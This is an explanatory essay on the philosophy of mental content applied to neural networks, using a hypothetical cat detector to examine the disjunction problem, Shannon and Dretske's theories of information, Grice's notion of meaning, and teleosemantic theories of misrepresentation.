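# Whether the Learned States of Neural Networks Can Misrepresent

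## What it means for a network's state to be wrong

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following programmed rules. Between input and output it computes long lists of numbers, many of which vary with things outside the program, such as whether a picture contains a face or whether the subject of a sentence is singular. Researchers usually call these lists representations. In ordinary use, a representation can be false, as when a map shows a bridge that no longer exists. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything inside a trained network can be false in this sense, or whether its internal states only correlate with the world, more or less closely.

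### States, training, probes and interventions

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed formula and passes on one number. The numbers a layer's units produce for a given input form that layer's activation vector, or "state" for short. The state changes with each input, but the weights are fixed after training.

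Training sets the weights. An algorithm runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output fell short of a target. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. For a language model, the first and largest round is pre-training, in which the target is the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, which shifts it towards answers that people score well.

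To find out what information a network's states carry, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes those states as its input. To test for grammatical number, for example, they run the network on sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the states at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the states carry information about number. The network may not use that information, as *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) points out in its review of how several fields use the word "representation".

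An intervention tests whether a network uses a particular state. The researcher changes the state in the middle of the computation and observes the output. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a simple example in which the researcher edits the state for the word "these" from plural to singular and checks whether "apple" becomes a likelier continuation than "apples". If it does, the network was relying on the edited state. The same paper reports that such interventions worked on Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, and confirmed that probes had found the record of the board that the model uses.

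Probes and interventions can together show that a state carries information and that the network depends on it. Millière and Buckner hold that this doesn't settle whether the state can be correct or incorrect.

### The cat detector

Suppose an image network is given 1,000 pictures, of which 100 show cats, 10 show raccoons and 890 show other things. One of its layers has a state K, which is a pattern that the layer's activation vector may or may not show. K fires when the vector shows that pattern.

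| Pictures | Number | K fires | K does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Raccoons | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Other things | 890 | 0 | 890 |

The numbers are invented, but K resembles real cases. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reported success in learning detectors for particular classes of object, including faces, from unlabelled images.

K fires 100 times, and on 95 of those occasions there is a cat. Since cats make up a tenth of the pictures, K's firing raises the probability of a cat from 10 to 95 per cent, which a probe would easily find. If K's content, meaning what must be true for K to be correct, is "cat", then K is wrong five times. If its content is "cat or raccoon of that sort", where "that sort" covers the five raccoons that set it off, then K is never wrong. The five cats that K missed are omissions, and they do not count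 as errors under either description as long as only a firing has content. The network and its firings are the same under both descriptions, and the table fits both equally well.

The disjunction problem is to explain why a state that both cats and some raccoons trigger means "cat" and is sometimes wrong, rather than "cat or raccoon" and always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known form of the problem to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The problem is most severe for the simplest causal theory, on which a state means whatever causes it. If Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat, this theory implies that her belief is about "a cat or a small fox", because the fox caused it. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), "all candidate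 errors are transformed into non-errors by their very occurrence".

More pictures would not help. If K fired on an otter in a thousand new pictures, the disjunction could be expanded to include the otter. A finer measure of information would not help either, as an example from Baker and colleagues shows. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for a cup that is on the right. It is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet their inner states depend on the scene just as tightly as those of a person without the glasses, and so carry the same amount of information.

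One might reply that the simple theory is too strict, and that a state should mean whatever it is positively correlated with. Sober, Shapiro and Roche observe in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that such a view easily allows for error. K is correlated with cats, so it means "cat" and is wrong the five times it fires without one. But K is also correlated with other things. Raccoons make up 1 per cent of all the pictures and 5 per cent of those on which K fires, so by the same rule K also means "raccoon" and is wrong 95 times. A reason to prefer one content to another is still hard to find. Sober and colleagues address the disjunction problem separately, by looking for circumstances in which natural selection would lead an organism to a belief with the content X rather than "X or Y".

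The disjunction problem can arise even when nobody has made a mistake. A person who hears "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of a dog. The question caused the thought, but no one wants to say that the thought is about the question, and nobody involved has a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* concludes from such cases that it may be too quick to treat the disjunction problem and the possibility of false belief as two aspects of the same thing.

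Whether a network's state is described as wrong has practical consequences for people who study the insides of networks. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published dialogue between an alignment researcher and a philosopher, gives the hypothetical example of a vector for horses that sometimes activates for a cow at night. A researcher who relies only on correlations will conclude that the vector represents a mix of things, when it may in fact represent horses and sometimes be wrong.

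### Loss, malfunction, false states and false sentences

People say a network "got it wrong" in at least four situations, only one of which involves a state with false content.

A high loss means that a network's output doesn't match the training target, which may itself be false. If the people who labelled the training pictures had labelled those five raccoons "cat", the answer "cat" would have added no loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a language model which always answers "I don't know" produces no falsehoods, yet does badly at the statistical task of pre-training, which is to match the distribution of the text. They also prove that lowering the pre-training loss leads to a model that outputs some falsehoods, even when the training text is free of errors.

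In a malfunction, something breaks. Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of the language model Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that one bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the reply. Another could drop the most probable token from consideration. This second kind of bug can spoil an answer even when every earlier state is the one the network was trained to produce. When K fires on a raccoon, by contrast, nothing need be broken, and every multiplication may be carried out correctly with the weights the network learned.

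Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, uses two falls on a staircase to distinguish malfunction from misrepresentation. In the first, a person falls because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten. Their eyes and brain are working properly, but they have misrepresented the number of steps. In the second, the person sees all twelve steps but falls because of arthritis, which is a malfunction without misrepresentation. The two can also coincide, as when a sudden neural accident causes double vision. Some theories that explain error in terms of function classify misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction, a failure to do a job, but they still need to distinguish it from faults such as a broken chip.

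A network can produce a true sentence even when one of its states is false, and a false sentence even when that state is correct. Suppose that K means "cat" and fires on a raccoon, but a later layer combines it with another state that responds to ringed tails, and the network's caption reads "a raccoon". K could also fire correctly on a cat, and a later step could garble the caption. When both the state and the output are wrong, the false state may or may not be the reason for the false output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a hypothetical network that almost always follows a simple procedure for comparing items. The paper suggests that, in one of the exceptions, it is natural to say that part of the network misrepresents two inputs as being the same, and perhaps that this helps to explain the wrong label. Establishing such a link in a real model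 is harder. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) probed language models for their record of very simple situations, recovered the complete record at best 53.8 per cent of the time, and left open whether the models' wrong predictions came from errors in the underlying states.

A sentence gets its meaning from a public language, so "Raccoons lay eggs" is false whether a zoologist, a parrot or a program produced it. The philosopher in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp* compares a language model's false statements to a false line in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only through its readers. A language model's hallucinations are fluent, confident sentences that are false or unsupported. Concluding from them that the network's state is false requires a further argument.

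None of this requires that the network be conscious or understand anything. Causal theories of content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, assume that a purely physical system could have states with content. Toribio discusses a bird that has come to avoid yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous, and that turns down a harmless yellow one. She calls this "mindless misrepresentation". In her view, the bird is working properly and nobody could blame it, but something has gone wrong in its foraging. The philosopher John Haugeland, who invented the example, denied that there were grounds for calling the bird's response a mistake. They disagree about where a standard of correctness comes from, and neither needs to settle what the bird experiences.

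### Where a standard could come from

The five firings on raccoons are the same kind of physical event as the 95 on cats, so calling them errors requires a standard that K can fail to meet. "Cat" is such a standard, but K can't fail to meet "whatever sets K off" or "cat or raccoon of that sort", which just lists the things that set it off. Something other than the record of when K fires must therefore make "cat" the right description. The strictest notion of information doesn't allow for error. Smoke in a forest indicates fire only if there is a fire, and under the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that a cat is present only if a cat is present.

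Many computer scientists call any state that carries information about the input a representation, whether or not it can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) deliberately leaves the capacity to misrepresent off its list of criteria, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Millière and Buckner, by contrast, hold that a genuine representation must be capable of being incorrect. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "representation". Someone who drops the criterion still has to explain what K's content is before anyone can say whether K was wrong about the raccoon.

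Philosophers have proposed several sources for the standard, including past selection. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive. A heart that has stopped still has that function. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that explains content by functions, treats brain states the same way. If a kind of state persisted because it tracked flies, then a state of that kind is wrong when a bee triggers it.

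Learning might also give a state a function, within one lifetime or one training run. Training on pictures labelled "cat" adjusted the weights that produce K, and perhaps it preserved K because K correlated with cats. K's function would then be to indicate cats, and K would be in error when it occurred in response to a raccoon.

Design and use might also set the standard for when a state is wrong. A computer's trackpad is for moving the cursor because its makers and users intend it to be. If a firm puts the cat detector in a pet door, K is supposed to let in only cats. Over the 1,000 pictures, K then fails ten times, shutting out five cats and wrongly firing for five raccoons. If the same network is put in a camera that counts furry night visitors to a garden, and those five raccoons are the sort its owner wants counted, none of K's firings is wrong, though K still misses some visitors. Baker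 and colleagues apply a similar standard to the brain. A region that responds to faces may also respond to an electrical outlet that looks like one, and relative to the task of identifying other humans, the response to the outlet is a misrepresentation. The drawback is that such a standard changes with the task, and somebody has to say which task counts.

The last candidate is the system's own predictions. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, argue that a state is supposed to indicate snakes rather than ropes to the extent that the system could itself discover its mistake. Someone who takes a rope for a snake, for example, expects it to move and can discover the mistake when it lies still. By this test, they deny that a feed-forward network, which passes its input through the layers once and stops, can be mistaken from its own point of view. If it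 classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as "old", it has correctly detected the wrinkles, and it makes no further prediction that could prove false. K could not be mistaken in this sense either if it belonged to a network that only labels single pictures. If the network also predicted the next frame of a film, a ringed tail where it had predicted a plain one would be evidence that K was wrong.

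## Information that cannot be false, 1948 to 1981

Each of these candidates adds something to the correlation between K and cats. Philosophers looked for such additions because existing notions of information did not allow for error. Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of 1948 measures how closely K and cats are connected, but it gives K no content. Dretske's theory of 1981 assigns content to a signal, but defines that content so that it is always true.

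### Shannon's measure

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* treats information as a reduction of uncertainty. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, illustrates this with the throw of a die, which reduces six possibilities to one and so generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information.

The quantity that matters for K is mutual information, which measures how far the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. In modern notation it is:

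I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Let X be whether a picture shows a cat, and Y whether K fires. Then p(x,y) is the probability that a given pair of values occurs together, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if K and cats had nothing to do with each other. The sum runs over the four possible pairs. The 1,000 pictures give these values:

| Pair | p(x,y) | p(x)p(y) | Contribution in bits |
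|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, K fires | 0.095 | 0.010 | +0.309 |
| Cat, K does not fire | 0.005 | 0.090 | −0.021 |
| No cat, K fires | 0.005 | 0.090 | −0.021 |
| No cat, K does not fire | 0.895 | 0.810 | +0.129 |

The total is about 0.40 bits. A tenth of the pictures show cats, so the initial uncertainty about whether a picture shows one is only 0.47 bits, and K removes about 84 per cent of it.

This figure describes the whole distribution of pictures and firings, and it doesn't show whether any single firing is correct. A second detector that fires exactly when K doesn't would have the same mutual information with "cat", 0.40 bits, because the formula doesn't depend on which value of Y goes with which value of X. Yet if its firing meant "cat", 895 of its 900 firings would be wrong.

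Whether one of K's firings is misleading depends on which question somebody has chosen to ask, so the negative contribution in the third row of the table, which covers the five raccoons, records errors only relative to a chosen question. Each of those firings lowered the probability that there was no cat, which was true, from 0.9 to 0.05. The logarithm of that ratio is about −4.2 bits, so the firing was misleading about cats. But the same firing raised the probability of "cat or raccoon of that sort" from 0.105 to 1, which is worth about +3.3 bits. The choice of question was the original difficulty, and picking the question about which K carries the most information on average makes it worse, because K's mutual information with the disjunctive condition is 0.44 bits, more than it has with "cat".

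Dretske also objects, more generally, that the content of a signal can't be averaged. One can average how much information two messages carry, but there is no average of the information that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the information that one's daughter is getting married. Similarly, Wu (2026) points out in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, a recent paper on language models, that a system can have high mutual information with some feature of its surroundings without any of its states representing that feature.

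### Spots and bells

In *Meaning*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1957) separates signs that can be false from signs that can't by distinguishing two senses of the verb "to mean". "Those spots mean measles" uses what he calls the natural sense. In this sense, if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots never meant measles, whatever the doctor thought.

Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and one can add without contradiction that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice calls this non-natural meaning. Two of his other tests hold for the rings but not for the spots. What the rings mean can be put in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), and from the fact that they mean it we can conclude that somebody, the conductor, meant it or should have meant it.

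K's firing on a raccoon could count as false only if it had non-natural meaning, as the bell does. But Grice explains non-natural meaning by people's intentions. Roughly, someone means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce a belief in an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. Grice says that a drawing of Mr X's wife with another man, made to show Mr X, means something non-naturally, but that a photograph of the same scene doesn't. The photograph would arouse Mr X's suspicions even if he came across it by accident, whereas the drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him.

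K is much closer to the photograph on this test. Pixels and weights produce the firing, and the later layers respond to it without recognising anyone's intention. If those are the only two kinds of meaning, K's firings have the natural kind, and none of them can be false. An account of error in K would need to explain how a firing can be mistaken, as the conductor's ring can, without relying on anyone's intention.

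### Dretske's definition

Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) tries to build that account from natural information, starting with individual signals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he began with an informational connection derived from the mathematical theory, not with causation as such. He kept the conditional probabilities from which Shannon's averages are computed, and used them to say what a particular signal carries:

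A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here s is a thing, F is a property it may have, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The clause about k alone means that a signal doesn't carry information the receiver's knowledge had already made certain. Because k differs between receivers, one signal can carry different information to each. Suppose a chess player learns that the opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If the player already knows that the knight could only have moved to that square or one other, because pieces occupy the rest, the message carries the information that the knight is on the other square. To someone who doesn't know this, it carries only the information that the knight is not on the first.

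The probabilities must reflect a lawful dependence, not a coincidence. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it is in but none about the room next door, even if that room is also at 72°F, because a change next door would not have changed the reading. The counts for K are therefore evidence about the relevant probabilities but don't define them.

By this definition, information is always true. Suppose that K's firing carries the information that a picture shows a cat. Then the probability of a cat, given the firing, is 1, so the probability that K fires without a cat is 0. If there are finitely many pictures and each has some chance of coming up, K never fires on a picture without a cat.

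When there are infinitely many possible cases, an event of probability 0 can still happen, so the conclusion depends on the lawful connection that Dretske requires. *The Logic of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (2013) makes this easier to see by translating his definition into modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Roughly, r carries the information that s is F if s is F in every relevant possibility in which r occurs. When r occurs, the actual situation is one of those possibilities, so s is F.

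Dretske regards this as a merit of the theory. In his view, false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. He wanted to explain knowledge as belief caused by information, and nobody can know something false.

### Why the probability has to be 1

Dretske offers several arguments for this strict requirement, one of which concerns conjunctions. If a probability of 0.9 were enough for a signal to carry information, a signal could give a probability of 0.91 to a ball's being red and 0.91 to its being large, but only 0.82 to its being both. It would then carry the information that the ball is red and the information that it is large, but not the information that it is red and large. Dretske finds this unacceptable, but it isn't obvious that he should, since anyone who reasons with probabilities already accepts that a conjunction can be less likely than either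 of its parts.

His argument from copying is harder to dismiss. Dretske holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He calls this the xerox principle, because a perfect copy of a perfect copy loses nothing. If an acoustic pattern carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button, then the pattern also carries the information that somebody is pressing the button. Any threshold below 1 breaks the principle. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and each link in a chain has a probability of 0.95. Ignoring cases where two mistakes cancel out, the probability across two links is about 0.90, which just meets the threshold, but across three it is about 0.86. The chain as a whole then fails to carry the information, although each link meets the threshold.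 This would matter in a neural network too, because it passes its results through many layers.

The remaining argument is about knowledge. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, a person who draws one without looking doesn't know that it is red, and Dretske asks why we should suppose that they have the information that it is. No probability below 1 is high enough for knowledge. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, for example, a ticket-holder can be almost certain of losing but can't know it before the draw.

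This argument only has force for someone who wants to explain knowledge in terms of information, and it is less clear that a theory of content needs the same link. *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary published alongside Dretske's summary, objects that in scientific practice some errors of observation have no cause that anyone can identify and remove, so a proper theory of observation has to treat them as irreducibly probabilistic. Later philosophers took this approach and defined information by changes in probability, without requiring certainty.

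### What K carries

On Dretske's definition, K does not carry the information that a cat is present, because the probability of a cat given that K fires is 0.95 and the definition requires 1. This applies to every firing, including the 95 on actual cats. The five firings on raccoons prevent any firing from carrying that information, rather than carrying false information themselves.

K does carry the information that the picture shows a cat or a raccoon. If the table gives the true probabilities, the probability of this is 1 when K fires and only 0.11 beforehand. K also carries the more specific information that the picture shows a cat or a raccoon of that sort. Dretske calls the less specific information "nested" in the more specific, as the information that something is a rectangle is nested in the information that it is a square. The book that contains *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's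 theory of content, later summarises Dretske's 1981 account in two claims. A state's informational content is everything that has a probability of 1 given the state, and its meaning is the part of this content that is nested in no other part. On this account, K as it stands means "cat or raccoon of that sort", a description that is always true when K fires.

Almost every network state that researchers describe as representing something in the outside world is in the same position as K, mainly because the network's input does not guarantee what is true in the world. Randomness inside the network matters less. With fixed weights and exact arithmetic, K's network computes the same state whenever it receives the same pixels, so its states can carry strict information about the pixels. But a lifelike toy could produce much the same picture as the animal. For a language model, the corresponding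 gap is between a text and what the text is about. A state may carry the information that the word "Paris" occurs in the prompt, but the prompt may say something false about Paris.

The probability can trivially reach 1 if each of the 1,000 pictures produces its own activation vector, because the vector then identifies the picture and, within that fixed set, determines whether it shows a cat. But the same could easily be true of a network with random weights that had learned nothing, so researchers mean more by a cat detector than strict information about a fixed set of examples. Strict information about cats in general, however, is too hard for them to find.

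### Holding the conditions fixed

Dretske anticipates the complaint that on his definition hardly anything carries information. The spring in a measuring instrument might weaken, the resistance in its wires might change, or a prankster might interfere. If all such possibilities counted, no instrument would carry information about what it measures. He replies that we disregard them by treating certain background conditions, which he calls channel conditions, as fixed and working out the probabilities given those conditions. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty when it has no food in it, even though it still contains molecules.

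We could make the same move for K. If the camera hangs in a house that raccoons never enter, we might treat their absence as a channel condition. By the figures in the table, K then fires only on cats, so its firing carries the information that a cat is present.

This has limits, because channel conditions are supposed to be stable and enduring, and one in a hundred of the original 1,000 pictures contains a raccoon. Dretske's own example of twins also counts against ignoring the raccoons. A person who sees Jimmy come through the door doesn't know that it is Jimmy if it could have been his twin Johnny, even when Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. Dretske admits that deciding which possibilities to set aside is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. The users' interests may settle the choice for an instrument or a house camera, but there is no obvious single set of conditions for a state inside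 a network that thousands of people use for different purposes.

Choosing the conditions by asking when K works properly would also be circular. *Covariance II* discusses the related proposal that a state means whatever would cause it under ideal conditions, and objects that a causal theory cannot specify those conditions in purely natural terms. For example, we would have no reason to prefer conditions in which K fires only on cats unless we already took K to mean "cat".

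Channel conditions would not allow K to fire with a false content, even if someone found a principled way to specify them. While no raccoon can get into the house, K carries true information about cats. Once raccoons can get in, the channel condition no longer holds, so K carries no information about cats.

### The learning period

Dretske knew that beliefs, unlike information, can be false, and he tried to explain how a state can be wrong by appealing to its history. He starts with maps, where a patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. If a map-maker mistakenly puts blue ink where there is only dry land, the patch still means water, and it is wrong. Each mark gets its meaning from the function of its kind, even when it fails to perform that function.

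Dretske suggests that brain states acquire their jobs through learning, without anyone assigning them. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, with feedback, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. This fixes what the structure means. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", another instance of the same structure has occurred with the same meaning, but this time it is false. The structure's content during learning is information, and the structure keeps that content afterwards even when the information is missing.

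Suppose that the training set contained many cats and no raccoons, and that by the end of training K fired only on the cats. On this account, K would then have acquired the content "cat". The 1,000 pictures came after training, so K's five firings on raccoons would be errors.

This resembles splitting data into a training set and a test set. Engineers adjust the weights on one set of pictures, then freeze them and count mistakes on pictures not used in training. In both cases, an early period shapes the system, which can then fail in a later one. But the engineers' pictures come with labels that determine which answers are mistakes, so engineers can count mistakes on the training pictures too. They don't have to work out what "cat" means from what the network responded to in training. In Dretske's account, the learning period itself has to supply the standard. It also has to end with a perfect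 correlation, or the state will never have carried the information it is supposed to preserve. Networks often finish training with some errors left, and if K still fired on one or two training pictures without a cat, "cat" would never have become its content.

### Fodor's objection

Fodor argued that the learning period doesn't solve the disjunction problem. He asked what would have happened if the later, supposedly mistaken cause had turned up during learning. Suppose K's training included no raccoons, but by the end its weights were such that a picture of a certain sort of raccoon would have made it fire. By Dretske's own account, information depends on lawful connections, which cover what would have happened as well as the examples that came up. So even at the end of training, K's firing guaranteed at most a cat or a raccoon of that sort. If that was the information K carried when its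 content was fixed, its later firings on such raccoons are correct.

How a child would have responded to an airplane earlier is a conjecture, but engineers can test a network because they save copies of its weights during training. They can run the last copy on the raccoon pictures and see whether K fires. If the weights haven't changed since, it will.

One of Dretske's replies to a different problem strengthens Fodor's point. Everything that is water contains oxygen atoms, so one might wonder why a child who has learned to recognise water doesn't have a concept of things containing oxygen. Dretske answers that we can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. The child doesn't respond to them, which shows that it hasn't become sensitive to oxygen. This test treats the child's response to samples from outside the lessons as evidence of what it learned. Its response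 to the airplane should then be evidence too, and it suggests that the child learned to pick out something broader than birds.

Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. She criticises combining that appeal with a natural meaning that stays the same over time. Wu instead thinks the appeal to learning takes for granted part of what the theory was supposed to explain, because a system must already have the right causal and functional organisation to acquire the job of responding to an indicator.

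A defender of the learning period could drop the appeal to what would have happened and rely only on what did happen. Artiga (2012) describes a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, inspired by Dretske. Prinz requires that a concept vary lawfully with the things it is about and that those things caused the concept to arise. A person's concept of water might respond equally well to some other clear liquid on a distant planet, but that liquid played no part in the concept's origin. Likewise, raccoons that never appeared in training could not be part of K's content. This answers Fodor, but it makes content depend on the accidents of the training set. If a single raccoon had appeared in training and helped to shape K, it would arguably be part of what K means.

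Another reply is that Fodor's question leaves out the teacher. If training had included a raccoon labelled "raccoon", K would have fired, the loss might have risen, and the algorithm would then have adjusted the weights, perhaps until K stopped firing on raccoons. This seems a fair description of learning with feedback, and it gives some reason to call K's later firings on raccoons mistakes. But the standard for a mistake then comes from what the feedback would have corrected, not from the information that K carried. Dretske himself later relied more heavily on a state's function, meaning what it is supposed to indicate, to explain how it can be wrong.

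## Error explained by function, 1984 to 1995

A thing can fail to perform its function and still have it, as a stopped heart does. In the 1980s several philosophers used this to explain how a state can have false content. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a theory of this kind in 1984. Dretske followed in 1986, and Karen Neander developed another version from the 1990s on. All of them hold that functions give states a standard they can fail to meet, but they appeal to different functions, so they disagree about which states are wrong.

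### From selection to a standard

An etiological theory derives a thing's function from its selection history. On such a theory, a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping.

An early version by the philosopher Larry Wright shows why the theory has to mention selection. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for each clause. The first clause implies that pumping isn't the function of a diseased heart that can't pump. The second clause counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, but letting the current through isn't its function. Later versions drop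 the first clause and require a past process that selected things of the same type because they did Z.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) argues for this appeal to history by asking what puts a defective thing in the same category as working ones. Resemblance isn't enough, because driftwood shaped like an oar isn't an oar. Typical behaviour doesn't settle it either, since most mating displays may fail to attract a mate. Millikan also considers Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Clouds, for example, have the function of producing rain in the water cycle. But on this account a thing must be able to do its job to have a function, so a heart that can't pump would have none.

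Accounts based on a thing's present abilities usually add that it must do its job under normal conditions. For a mouse, Millikan argues, these are roughly the conditions in which earlier mice's dispositions actually helped them survive. She rejects average conditions because throwing every other mouse into outer space would change the average but not what is normal for the mouse that remained. She also rejects the best conditions for survival, since those include a world without cats. History determines which conditions are normal on her account, so it avoids the circularity that threatened Dretske's channel conditions.

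On these theories, the claim that a heart is supposed to pump only describes such a history and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

A failing heart isn't false, however, so a theory of content also needs a function whose performance depends on a match between a state and some condition in the world. One of Millikan's examples is the beaver, which splashes its tail on the water to make nearby beavers dive for cover. The practice persisted because past splashes helped those beavers when there was danger, so a splash is supposed to coincide with danger. If a beaver splashes when there is no danger, the splash is wrong, even though it sounds the same as any other.

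### What a state is supposed to indicate

Dretske's later theory separates two kinds of meaning that a sign can have. The philosopher Feser (2010) explains the distinction with a broken doorbell. If it rings when nobody has pressed the button, the ringing doesn't naturally mean that somebody did, since natural meaning can't be false. But we still take the ringing to mean this, because a doorbell's function is to signal that somebody is pressing the button. Dretske calls this functional meaning. People give a doorbell its function, so he looked for natural functions, which would most plausibly come from biological needs.

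According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Dretske's theory, states of type R represent C if selection or learning recruited them for indicating C and for causing some movement. Dretske kept his strict definition of indication but, at least for the simplest representations, dropped the clause about what the receiver already knows, because a theory that explains content can't assume knowledge, which already has content. An R has to indicate C only during recruitment. Afterwards it is still supposed to indicate C but may fail to.

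Dretske tested this on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the surrounding magnetic field. The earth's field lines slope, and Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains that swimming along them takes such bacteria down towards the mud, where there is little oxygen. Dretske's bacteria can't survive in oxygen-rich water, so a bar magnet held nearby can kill them by leading them upwards. The Exploratorium's *Magnetic Bacteria* describes how bacteria of this kind change direction when an observer turns a magnet.

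Dretske saw that whether this counts as a natural mistake depends on how we describe the magnets' function. If their function is to indicate oxygen-poor water, they misrepresent when the bar magnet turns them. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are correct, and the bacterium dies because the field no longer leads to safety. The history supports both descriptions, because the magnets indicated oxygen-poor water by indicating the field. A second sense, such as one that detected oxygen-poor water by its dim light, would not help, because the bacterium's state might then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light", and it would still be correct.

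In 1986 Dretske tried to solve this problem by requiring learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearby signs that its state could indicate instead. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the animal dies and can learn no more. For a network whose weights are fixed after training, the list is complete as soon as training ends. The requirement would also deny determinate content to innate perception. In 1988 Dretske dropped the learning requirement as a condition for having content, and kept it only for the kind of content that explains behaviour. This left him without an explanation of how an innate state can be about something distant.

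The strict definition of indication causes a separate problem. Selection can favour a state for indicating C only if some of its occurrences indicate C. Under the strict definition, an occurrence indicates C only if every occurrence of the state in that setting comes with C, so there could be no false alarms during recruitment. Fodor doubted that recruitment would be free of false alarms often enough, given that they occur later.

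### What the users of a state need

Millikan's theory doesn't require such reliability. It bases a state's content on what the systems that use the state, which she calls consumers, need in order to do their own jobs, rather than on what the state indicates. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys that hear the calls run into trees, look up or look down. A call is true when the behaviour it prompts would be appropriate to the hearers' survival, so the call that sends them into the trees means that there is a leopard.

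The consumer may be another part of the same animal. A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past its eyes. Its prey-catching system, whose function is to feed the frog, uses a state of the visual system. In the past, the prey-catching system fed the frog only when there was food where the frog snapped. For Millikan, that is why the state means that there is frog food there. Likewise, the mechanisms that use the bacterium's magnets work properly only when the magnets point towards less oxygen, so on her account the magnets represent the direction of less oxygen.

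The state only needs to have matched the condition often enough to make relying on it worthwhile. Suppose that diving reduces a beaver's fitness by 1 unit and that ignoring a real threat reduces it by 100. If a fraction p of splashes come with danger, ignoring them all loses an average of 100p units per splash, so diving is better whenever p is greater than 0.01. A splash can therefore mean danger even if it is false 95 times in 100.

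Critics object that this makes contents too specific. A frog gained nothing from an infected fly, or from a fly it caught while a crow stood nearby, so its state might mean "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity, which the frog also needs, because she counts only conditions that normally vary with the state. It is less clear that she can exclude the conditions about infection and crows.

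The philosopher Paul Pietroski argued that Millikan's theory can also assign a content the animal knows nothing about. He imagined colour-blind creatures, the kimu, in which a mutation produces a brain state B in response to red. They enjoy the sensation, and every morning they climb a hill to see something red. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf about, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and asks how else a tortoise could think that there is food somewhere, since it can't see that something is nutritious.

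### What the producing system responds to

Neander explains what a state represents by the function of the system that produces it. Millikan and Papineau had argued that this can't work, because a function is an effect that selection favoured, and what a state represents is often its cause. Neander replies that responding to something is an effect that selection can favour. A visual system may have persisted partly because red things caused it to go into a certain state. If so, the system has the function of producing that state in response to red, and the state means "red".

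The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory with two conditions. A state R in a sensory system represents C, and not some nearer link in the causal chain, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. where selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer link, it did so because that was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

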